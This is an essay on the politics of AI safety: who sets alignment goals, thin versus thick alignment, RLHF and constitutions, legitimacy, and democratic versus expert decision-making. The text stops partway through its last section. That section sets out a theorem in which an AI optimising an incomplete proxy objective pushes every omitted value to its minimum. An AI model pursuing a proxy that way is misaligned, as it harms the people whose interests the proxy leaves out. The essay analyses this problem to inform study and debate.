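# AI safety on whose terms: who sets its goals, and whether the people affected accept them

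## The question Lazar and Nelson asked, and the terms it needs

AI safety is research and practice meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For the most advanced systems, it is mainly companies, researchers and governments who decide which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. Many of the people who live with the results have no part in these decisions. In July 2023, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised this issue in the title of a one-page editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*

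### The editorial and its setting

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and large language models (systems that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text) spread quickly. Lazar and Nelson wrote that many people were looking to AI safety for answers. They described major AI companies as "purportedly" investing heavily in the field while cutting "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from systems already in use.

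Press reports from the preceding months confirm the cuts. Wagner's *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (2023) reports that in January 2023 Twitter dismissed staff who worked on hate speech. Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023) adds that Microsoft cut its entire AI ethics and society team and that Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers. But Microsoft said that it still had hundreds of employees working on AI ethics, Meta said that most of the disbanded team now worked with product groups, and a Google spokesperson called the reports about Google inaccurate. Central teams did shrink or disappear, but it is harder to establish from outside whether the companies did less of the work overall.

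The investment is the more doubtful half of the contrast. On 5 July 2023, nine days before the editorial, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. The announcement calls this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and gives one sentence, near the end, to "related sociotechnical problems". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

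Lazar and Nelson also pointed to the United Kingdom, which had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce (foundation models are general-purpose systems of the kind behind ChatGPT). Safety was one of the taskforce's several aims. The UK government announced the funding in April 2023 in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, which spoke of "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption of safe and reliable models. It planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement. The government later named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and said the taskforce would lead AI safety research.

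Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety cannot adequately address critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They reasoned that digital technologies, left unchecked, serve the pursuit of power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*).

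The first part of the claim is easier to defend, because better engineering will not remove a harm that comes from what a firm or a government does with a system that works exactly as its engineers intended. The word "only" is harder to defend. A filter that stops a model from giving out instructions for a biological weapon plausibly limits a danger on its own, although somebody still has to decide what to filter and who is exempt. Lazar himself said at a Stanford workshop in November 2023 that the best hope was to integrate deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, according to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024).

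### What "sociotechnical" adds, and what it leaves open

A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the institutions, incentives and people around it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, and takes from systems engineering the idea that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole combination. For example, a model that sorts hospital patients by urgency may be safe when a nurse has time to check its output, but dangerous if the hospital cuts the nurse's post because it bought the model. Testing the model alone would not detect this difference.

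The idea predates the 2023 editorial. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposed commitments for considering stakeholders' values and needs democratically. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) criticized sociotechnical inquiry within AI safety for still being limited to catastrophes that threaten human survival. The title of a later response to the International AI Safety Report, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), indicates that the argument continued after the editorial.

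A sociotechnical analysis widens what experts examine, but it does not by itself answer the question in the editorial's title, because it leaves open who decides. Experts can study incentives and power carefully without consulting anyone, though the approach may well lead them to ask the people affected.

How AI safety is defined bears on who sets its goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Others want a narrower definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it influences whom the public treats as an expert and whose concerns enter political discussion. Even with an agreed boundary, people must still judge how much risk is tolerable. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, conventional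 safety science seeks to keep risks within an acceptable threshold, but whether a threshold is acceptable depends on who is judging it.

The candidates are the affected publics, meaning groups whose lives an AI system or a safety measure changes, whether or not they use it. They include tenants whose landlords screen applicants with a model and patients whose doctors rely on a chatbot. Participants in the Stanford workshop warned against treating current users as the only people qualified to speak, because some communities may need a say before they have access to the technology.

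### Thin and thick alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour conform to chosen goals or values. This definition leaves open who chooses them, and OpenAI's researchers have given different answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they wanted models to act as the user intends. A year later, the superalignment team wrote of "human intent". A user and humanity at large can want different things, and one user can want to harm another person. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued at the Stanford workshop that alignment researchers wrongly assume a single set of human desires and needs, when that set is politically and philosophically contested.

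Nelson's own answer is "thick alignment", which she set out in a lecture at Oxford in October 2023. Kyle Van Oosterum's report of the lecture, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, preserves her definition. Thick alignment covers sociotechnical approaches that analyse AI systems through description and context, including how people use them, who profits, who holds power and what the systems mean to people, and that in doing so "both reflect and constitute human values". She borrowed the adjective from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description in Geertz's sense records what people do, and a thick one also recovers what their actions mean to them, which usually takes time spent among them. (The essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* uses the same phrase but derives it from the philosopher Bernard Williams.)

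Thin alignment, by contrast, is the technical work of encoding values in a model. An engineer starts with a value, such as "be supportive", and checks whether the model's answers reflect it. Nelson wants people to ask earlier where the value came from, in what setting the model will act on it, and who might object, and she wants those affected to take part in the discussion. In her view, the values partly come from that discussion, so nobody could list them all beforehand.

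Nelson gave an example in an interview with Caroline Green, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026). Some young people have become deeply attached to chatbots, and some of them have gone on to harm or kill themselves. Nelson said those chatbots had probably passed some minimum of safety testing and would give fairly reliable outputs for the expected range of inputs. She calls thin alignment the "bare minimum". But people also turn to chatbots for therapy and companionship, and a thick approach would have anticipated such ordinary behaviour before release.

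Nelson's model for the earlier discussion is the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. She argued that when a Chinese researcher edited human genes, years of prior debate allowed the international community to condemn the act quickly, whereas after a death linked to a chatbot, people argue over whether the chatbot, the child or someone else is to blame. The precedent supports her case only modestly, because by her own account the prior debate did not stop the gene editing, and a single case cannot show that the debate produced the agreement. Thick alignment also has no stated test for when a system has passed, and no stated procedure for when the people consulted disagree. It is best understood as a demand on the process, which companies could meet well or badly.

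### Where somebody's choice enters the training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the answers that human raters prefer. Valenzuela and Harding describe three steps. Researchers first collect people's preferences between the model's outputs. They use these to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how far humans would approve of any new output. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted approval. Researchers make most of the choices about values in the first step, when they decide which outputs to compare, whom to ask, and what to tell them to look for. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 40 labellers from the hiring platforms Upwork and ScaleAI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). OpenAI's researchers trained the labellers, wrote detailed instructions for each task,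 and checked how far the labellers agreed with the researchers' own labels on a sample of sensitive material. Labellers' ratings were also the main measure of the finished model's quality.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of that human feedback with feedback from a model. Its designers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model compares possible answers against a principle and picks the better one. These choices train a reward model, and the last step is the same as in RLHF. Whoever drafts the list now chooses the principles. One principle in *Constitutional AI* (2022) is to avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and another requires a "socially acceptable manner" without naming a society. Drafters also choose how much to spell out. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional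 AI*, found that the largest dialogue models could learn to be harmless from a single general principle, though specific principles were still of some use for steering them. A short constitution leaves more to whatever the model has learned from its training text. People still make choices when statistical methods are used to select principles. For *C3AI* (2025), researchers reduced 185 candidate principles to 14 that they judged most informative, robust and important, but people first had to assemble the 185 and decide what those criteria meant.

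*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that a written constitution has the advantage that people can read and inspect it, whereas RLHF leaves values implicit in thousands of ratings. Outsiders can object to specific parts of a constitution, but being able to read it does not give them a vote. At the time of the Stanford workshop, Anthropic's researchers had generally written the constitutions without public input.

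The raters' role also matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgement on a larger scale. Under "evidence", their answers tell the designers something they want to know, such as what people find offensive. Under "authority", raters have standing to settle the matter. The InstructGPT arrangement looks closest to extension, since the researchers wrote the instructions and used their own labels as a check. A more diverse group of raters under the same arrangement might supply better information, but would have no more authority than the first 40.

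### Justified rules and accepted rules

This kind of standing is a question of legitimacy, which has two senses. Normative legitimacy is having the right to set rules for others. Sociological legitimacy is being seen as having that right by the people subject to the rules. A similar distinction applies to the rules themselves. Acceptance means that people actually agree to a rule, and acceptability means that they could reasonably agree to it. Van Oosterum, reporting Nelson's lecture, writes that those who exercise power must justify it in terms everyone can reasonably accept, which is a standard of acceptability. Nelson appeals to acceptance when she tells companies that people will not adopt AI widely while half of them or more distrust it.

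Suppose an AI assistant refuses to calculate a user's dose of lithium, a psychiatric drug that is harmful at doses only slightly above the effective one, and refers the user to a pharmacist. Tests have shown that the model sometimes misreads kidney results, the errors can kill, and the pharmacist's advice is free. Users resent the refusal as patronising and few accept the rule, but a patient who knew the error rate could reasonably agree to it.

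Suppose next that the assistant refuses to tell anyone who mentions illegal drugs how to reverse an opioid overdose, and that a poll finds a large majority support this rule. The refusal protects nobody and withholds information that could save a life. People who use drugs, and friends who are with them, have good reason to reject the rule. Its popularity among people who will never need the information does little to outweigh that reason.

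Resentment of a rule can still be evidence about whether the rule is good. If most complaints about the lithium rule came from places where no pharmacist answers at weekends, the case for it would be weaker than its designers had believed. Even if the rule is good, that does not give the company that wrote it the right to decide what millions of patients may ask.

Real disputes mix these questions. At the Stanford workshop, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented a study in which members of marginalised groups discussed how a model should behave. Participants reported that taking part helped them feel empowered. Some audience members doubted that this could make the resulting rules legitimate, because a leading AI developer ran the study and its researchers drafted the rules from the discussions. The participants' reports are evidence of how they saw the process, but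 the audience members were asking whether the developer had the right to run it.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee made both kinds of claim. Kyle (2025) said that the change matched "public expectations" and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He cited no survey or consultation to show what the public expected, and a reader would have to ask the public to test that claim. He also said that his department was already dealing with bias through other programmes. That reason does not depend on public opinion, and a reader can test it by looking at the programmes.

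## Arguments about who has the right to set safety goals

Companies write most of the rules that govern how widely used AI models behave. Political philosophers disagree about what could give a company, or anyone else, the right to do so. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of making an AI system obey constraints from the normative problem of determining what those constraints should be. For the normative problem, they compare an epistocratic approach, which derives the constraints from philosophical theories or leaves them to people judged expert in values, with a democratic approach, which leaves them to the people affected.

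A company's use of RLHF or constitutional AI does not show which approach it has taken. Philosophers could draft a constitution or the public could vote on one, and either group could decide what raters should reward. Steingrüber and Baum complain that writers on alignment often mistake these techniques for answers to the normative problem.

### Why disagreement about values creates a problem

Their argument starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree, and so do ethical theories, about which considerations matter to a decision and how much weight each deserves. Anyone who notices this should become less sure of their own answers. They should also become unsure whether questions of value have correct answers at all, whether those answers are the same for everyone, and whether there is a reliable way to find them. AI systems add a difficulty because they face constraints beyond morality.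 Taking food from a supermarket's bin, for example, may be morally fine but illegal. A designer has to decide how to combine law, manners and morals, and people disagree about that too.

If designers knew for certain that their constraints were correct, they could justify imposing them by showing why. Since they don't, Steingrüber and Baum conclude that the justification has a gap. Democratic approaches try to fill this gap politically. Designers still cannot prove that the constraints are right, but they can point out that everyone subject to them had a say.

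Being certain of the right values would probably not give designers the right to build them into AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) takes from John Rawls the idea that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true morality would probably be unable to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so building AI on it would still impose it on people who disagreed. For Gabriel, the problem is this disagreement, which remains even when the designers have no doubts. His view fits ordinary convictions better than the view that certainty is enough, since a doctor who knows which treatment is best still has no right to give it to a competent adult who refuses.

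### Whether the public would choose better

Some arguments for democratic approaches are instrumental, meaning that they appeal to better results. One is that people know what is good for them, or at least know it better than experts do. If experts share a bias against some group, its members are unlikely to vote to disadvantage themselves. Steingrüber and Baum reply that defenders of this argument must estimate how biased the experts are, show that a public vote would be less biased, and deal with cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests, such as Brexit and the climate crisis. The argument is also limited in AI safety because many safety rules protect someone other than the user, and knowing what is good for oneself does not help in deciding how much risk a stranger should bear.

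The other instrumental argument is that large groups judge more accurately than individuals. It usually rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

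Three voters are enough to show the effect. If each is right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three may be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. With 101 such voters, the majority's accuracy is about 0.98.

By the same calculation, a majority is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of three voters is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. With 101 voters, this probability falls to about 0.02.

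Questions of value strain every one of these assumptions:

- **Independence.** People take many of their values from the same families, religions and media. If all the voters copy one commentator who is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.6, however many of them there are.
- **Competence.** Nobody has an answer key for how a model should weigh a user's privacy against a stranger's safety, so nobody can check whether voters are at 0.6 or at 0.4.
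- **A correct answer.** The theorem needs one to exist. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this sits badly with the uncertainty about correct answers that motivated democratic approaches in the first place.
- **Two options.** With three or more, majority preferences can form a cycle in which no option beats all the others.

Condorcet's jury theorem has versions with weaker independence and competence assumptions, but somebody would have to show that these hold for AI alignment. The theorem also applies to experts. A majority of three experts who are each right with probability 0.7 is right with probability 0.784, and it takes 15 voters at 0.6 to match them. A public of millions would easily do better than the panel if it met the assumptions, so the dispute is about whether it does. The theorem is most useful for the parts of a safety decision that have factual answers, such as whether users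 will understand a warning.

### When a refusal is coercion

Other arguments for democratic approaches are that letting experts decide is wrong regardless of the results, because it gives some people illegitimate authority over others or lets them coerce others illegitimately. Authority is the power to give people reasons to act by issuing commands, as a teacher does with pupils. Coercion restricts people's freedom to act as they wish. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry with AI. A self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed, for example, keeps its passenger below that speed without issuing a command. If anyone is coercing the passenger, it is the person or organisation that chose the limit.

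The argument from coercion then has to establish four things:

1. People can be coerced through an AI system's constraints.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. An epistocratic approach could not prevent it.

Whether a constraint on an AI system coerces people depends on their alternatives. If a shopping assistant refuses to order meat but its user can easily switch assistants or buy meat elsewhere, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, the user has lost a real freedom. This test concerns users, but AI also affects people who can't choose which system is used, such as a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with a model.

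Defenders of democratic approaches usually argue that the coercion would be unjustified because coercion always needs a justification and uncertainty about values removes the obvious one. This makes them fairly sure that coercion is wrong but unsure about values in general. They can answer that people are more certain of some values than of others. They must also address rules for deciding under moral uncertainty, which might supply a different justification. One such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend, multiplies the value each moral theory assigns to an action by a weight given to that theory, then adds the results.

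An invented example shows why people might not accept this method as a substitute for having a say. Suppose the designers give a weight of 0.2 to a theory on which ordering meat is very bad (−100) and 0.8 to one on which it is mildly good (+5). The total is −20 + 4 = −16. If refusing scores zero, the assistant refuses, although its designers think ordering the meat is probably fine. A user who gives the first theory a weight of only 0.02 gets a total of +2.9 and the opposite answer. Gabriel argues more generally that people who use such a method still have to justify their conclusions to others who reasonably disagree about how likely each theory is.

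A democratic procedure might also fail to supply the justification. Every procedure has rules, such as equal votes or inclusive discussion, and these rest on values that some participants may reasonably reject. Somebody therefore has to justify the procedure before it can justify anything else, which Steingrüber and Baum call a bootstrapping problem. They add that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a bare minimum. If designers then add stricter rules to make the system safe, they again impose rules that not everyone accepted.

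Finally, an epistocratic approach might prevent coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several differently aligned systems. This is attractive for issues like eating meat and gendered language, but it fails for the rules that matter most to AI safety. A rule against helping to make a biological weapon protects nobody if another assistant will help. The people who write such rules intend them to have no exceptions, so the freedom to choose another system cannot be what makes the rules legitimate.

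Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own. At least in some settings, they favour hybrids that combine expert judgement, input from the people affected, and safeguards against AI monopolies. They leave open who should make which decisions.

Another argument does not depend on a claim about coercion. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that developers can relate to the people affected as equals only by listening to them and taking what they say seriously. This holds even if listening does not improve the system. They accept that a fair procedure is sometimes worth a worse outcome. This is plausible when a city automates decisions about unemployment benefits, but less so when the worse outcome includes deaths among people who were not consulted.

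### Fair procedures and public reasons

Gabriel asks whether there is a fair way to decide on principles for AI without moral agreement, and considers three approaches. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. But rights against harm, which have wide support, leave many choices open. Rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance but have less support worldwide.

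Another way to set the goals is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society, so they cannot favour themselves. The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or through voting and discussion. Gabriel sees more promise in voting and discussion, because individual preferences are often inconsistent and adding them up ignores how benefits are distributed.

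He later developed the idea of fair process with Geoff Keeling. Their paper *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two common targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties at once, and that the usual justification for both is of the wrong kind. In a passage that Steingrüber and Baum quote, they warn that aligning AI with a given moral scheme may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". They propose that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes, which they think can meet a standard of public justification.

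Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the 2023 editorial, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that power is legitimate only if it is possible to determine whether those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He also argues that consent must be current, and that people cannot tell whether they still consent to something they cannot see. Those in power therefore owe explanations first to the political community, and only secondarily, if at all, to the individual a decision concerns. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to give the community explanations in general, or the material to construct them.

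*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's requirements, which go beyond publishing a list of rules. A system's operators must also show that the training data were appropriate evidence, that the decision process is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. A company whose safety filter blocks medical questions would therefore have to explain what it tested and why it accepted the errors. That explanation would let the public judge whether the company has the right to run the filter, but it would not create that right. A company could explain itself fully to people who have no means of changing anything.

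### Well-aligned systems that people do not accept

Gabriel and Lazar are mainly concerned with normative legitimacy, while the legal scholar Gilad Abiri focuses on whether people recognise power as rightful. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a system can pursue good objectives safely and still lack legitimacy because the people who live under it do not accept its makers' right to set those objectives. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could cause a full-blown legitimacy crisis.

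Abiri's main precedent is social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few firms should control what others see. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions and gives reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can make the decisions fairer but cannot justify Meta's power to make them. The precedent shows that a useful service can lose public acceptance. It is weaker evidence that a well-aligned AI service would lose it, since many critics of social media also objected to the platforms' effects on people.

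Abiri proposes three principles for lawmakers:

- **Integration.** Rules for AI should come from institutions that people already accept as rule-makers. For government systems this means statutes or agency rules. For private ones it could mean industry codes under a regulator's supervision.
- **Familiarity.** People should be able to find the rules, understand them and predict how they will apply. This calls for rulebooks in plain language, stable categories, and a public record of what changed and why, in forms that the particular society trusts.
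- **Contestation.** Anyone with a consequential decision against them should be able to get an impartial review within a fixed time, with reasons and a remedy. The company should not control what the reviewers may see.

Experiments give these principles uneven support. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants saw the algorithm as fairer when they could discuss and change the result, but not when they were told how it worked. Even so, 80% of the groups left the division as it was. These findings support contestation more than familiarity, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may simply have found that they could not improve on the result.

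Acceptance can also be misplaced. Abiri cites research in which respondents in China saw a policy as more legitimate when it was put into legal form, even when the policy was online censorship and the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Cues of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri takes this as evidence that legal form matters, and he warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations display procedures that change little. But the finding also shows that a government can get people to accept a rule that it could not justify to those it silences.

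His remedy is to let political communities write the rules. Using existing law would be quicker, since communities have already written it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to comply with the law as if they were human actors. A system that writes advertisements would refrain from fraud, whether or not the law on fraud applies to software. Gabriel and Lazar are among the paper's authors. They do not expect people to agree on what is morally right, but legislatures and courts have procedures for settling what is lawful, and in democracies those procedures are at least meant to be public and accountable. Law also contains detailed cases and methods for resolving conflicts between principles. Anthropic's original constitution, by contrast, listed values that could conflict and gave little guidance on which should prevail.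 The revised version is meant to correct this.

Legal alignment moves some value choices from companies to legislatures and courts. Kolt and colleagues recognise that somebody must still decide which country's law applies when the developer, the server, the user and an injured third party are all in different countries. Legal ideas such as intent do not transfer easily to software. Unjust laws are a harder problem. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, and he would build in some limits even against practices with wide local support. Kolt and colleagues themselves describe legal compliance as a "lower bound". Most decisions about what a chatbot may say are lawful either way, so the company would still make them.

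### The case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds, and that meeting it would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that lead to injustice, be morally short-sighted, and not fit the injustices that prompted the demand.

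As *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reconstructs the first objection, participation is expensive and slow and may produce worse decisions. It is justified despite these drawbacks where power is coercive, has pervasive effects, or binds people into a shared scheme of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI creates none of these conditions. On this view, AI coerces only in areas that were already coercive, such as the courts, and the pervasive effects come from the social structures around it.

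Supporters of participation may find the objection about resources the most uncomfortable. The people an AI system is most likely to harm often lack the time, money and connections to take part, so an open process tends to attract those who have them. Voters already elect legislatures that pass laws on AI. A more participatory process will also not necessarily stop a hiring system from discriminating, since a majority can share the prejudice. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

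Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. The point is fair, but it supports less than they want. People cannot opt out of the electricity grid either, and most countries deal with this through regulators, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. In practice the two sides propose fairly similar things. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups to take part, not everybody, and they call for regulation and outside audits. They also insist that participants should be able to refuse a system altogether, which participants in AI design often cannot do.

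Wielinga and Buijsman reply to the duplication objection that a general law leaves many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on generated text does not mean the public has decided that firms may replace translators with AI. They would reduce the burden on participants by paying them and by involving them more in governing AI systems than in designing them, since design takes more work. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they grant that democratization may have drawbacks.

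Himmelreich's case against the idea that more participation is always better is persuasive, but it does much less to justify companies setting their own limits. If public bodies should set the limits because they answer to voters, then a company that sets its own where no public body has acted still lacks a mandate.

Another argument for leaving decisions to specialists is that they know more. Estimating whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires knowledge of biology, access to the model, and test results that may be dangerous to publish. A citizens' panel cannot do this work, and a panel that ignored specialists' estimates would endanger others. Specialists also know which options exist. For example, the public might ask for a filter that blocks every dangerous answer and no harmless ones, and engineers can explain that nobody knows how to build one.

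This is a strong argument for giving specialists control over the estimate, but not over how much danger is tolerable, because a biologist's training gives her no better standing than anyone else on that question. The two are hard to separate in practice, since specialists influence what others worry about when they decide which risks to measure. That is a reason to make them explain their choices, as Lazar's duty would require. Donahue's *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* adds a reason to keep decisions with the public, which is that expert rule, including rule by AI, would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement even if it escaped the common objections.

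### Catastrophe as a goal that everyone shares

Many people who work on extreme risks would say that this debate matters less for their part of the field. People disagree about politeness, fairness and free speech, but nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe that kills millions, because it would ruin almost any plan they had, whatever their religion or politics. On this view, a company doesn't need to consult the public to know that it should prevent such a catastrophe, and waiting to do so could take too long. The view has some support in theory, since Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil of ignorance would probably agree that AI should be safe from accidents and misuse, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody.

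The argument holds for some rules. A model should refuse to help a user start a pandemic, and a company doesn't need a vote to decide that. Most safety decisions are more complicated because they trade one risk or drawback for another.

Suppose that releasing a new system carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that another year of testing would halve that chance. The system would also help doctors treat a fatal disease. A patient who will die within the year without it could reasonably want it released now, while a healthy twenty-year-old could reasonably want the extra year of testing. The company's shareholders gain from an early release but face the same danger as everyone else. They all want to avoid catastrophe, but that shared goal doesn't settle their disagreement about how much risk is acceptable in return for which benefit, even if specialists agree on the figures.

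Safety measures also burden some people more than others. A company could restrict detailed answers about viruses to users at recognised institutions. Scientists at a large university would hardly notice, but a health worker in a country with few such institutions might lose a useful source of help. The rule may still be right, but she has reason to ask who decided that she should lose this help. Saying that everyone wants to avoid a pandemic would not answer her question.

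People have agreed on broad terms before while disagreeing about what they mean. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The reviewers found that the guidelines converged on five principles, including avoiding harm, but differed substantially over what the principles meant, whom they concerned and how to apply them. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel asks whether such terms are placeholders that conceal disagreement, and the same question applies to "safety".

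People behind the veil would care about more than safety. Gabriel suggests that they might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. A strong version of this principle would require AI to benefit the worst-off people most. Anyone who relies on the veil to show that safety is a shared goal should therefore also consider what it implies about how to divide the risks, burdens and benefits.

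### Who counts as affected

If the people affected should have a say, someone has to determine who they are. The traditional answer in democratic theory is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, examines this principle. The principle is partly circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who decides. For example, if only a company's customers vote on whether its model may imitate living artists, the artists become affected if the customers vote yes.

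Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts that virtually everyone in the world should then have a say in virtually everything. This seems absurd for a local matter, but less so for a general-purpose AI model, which people use in most countries and which may change the work and safety of many who never use it. Maas and Moreno Inglés let the number of people included depend on a system's reach, since a medical tool concerns fewer people than a system for public administration, which concerns fewer than ChatGPT.

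Including distant people is mainly a practical problem. They exist and have opinions that a developer could in principle ask for, but no institution represents them in the developer's decisions. Erman and Furendal (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, find that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties needed for political legitimacy. Asking a sample of people is easier than asking everyone, but the method of selection matters. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may more readily accept representatives they have elected, and that a lottery may produce representatives who resemble them more. One could also give more influence to people with more at stake, but someone would first have to measure the stakes, and the groups concerned would probably dispute the result.

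The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it seems to include future people, since a catastrophe could prevent them from existing and a badly chosen rule could shape their lives for centuries. But they cannot take part, and nobody can ask them what risks they would accept. It is also not settled who they will be, because large decisions about technology influence which people meet and have children.

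Others can speak for future generations, and some AI safety researchers justify their priorities partly by those generations' interests. Those interests are real, and living voters could easily neglect them. But a representative of future people is unusually hard to hold to account, because those people cannot correct or dismiss her. One representative might want to slow AI down to avoid extinction, while another might want to speed it up so that later generations inherit its benefits. It would be safer to let these representatives demand reasons for a decision and delay it, but leave the decision itself to bodies that living people can replace.

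## Formal results on leaving people out and on combining their views

A theorem from technical AI safety research gives a reason to doubt that affected people will benefit, or at least lose nothing, when developers leave them out of decisions. But results from voting theory show that including everyone does not settle what the decision should be.

### What happens to values that an objective omits

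*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who gives an AI agent a simplified version of her goals. In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numerical features. The designer's utility, which measures how good she finds that state, rises whenever any feature rises. She can tell the agent about only J of the features, where J < L. The agent's objective, called a proxy, rises with each of those J features and does not depend on the others.

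Resources are limited, so at some point raising one feature means lowering another. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

Suppose the robot improves the proxy until no further improvement is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every omitted feature is then at its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, which contradicts the assumption that it could not be improved further.

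Their example is a content recommendation platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Overall utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two features the proxy includes.

A further theorem gives two conditions under which the robot eventually pushes utility down to any level, however low. The first is roughly that, for any chosen level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of affordable states with at least that utility must be compact.) The second is that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

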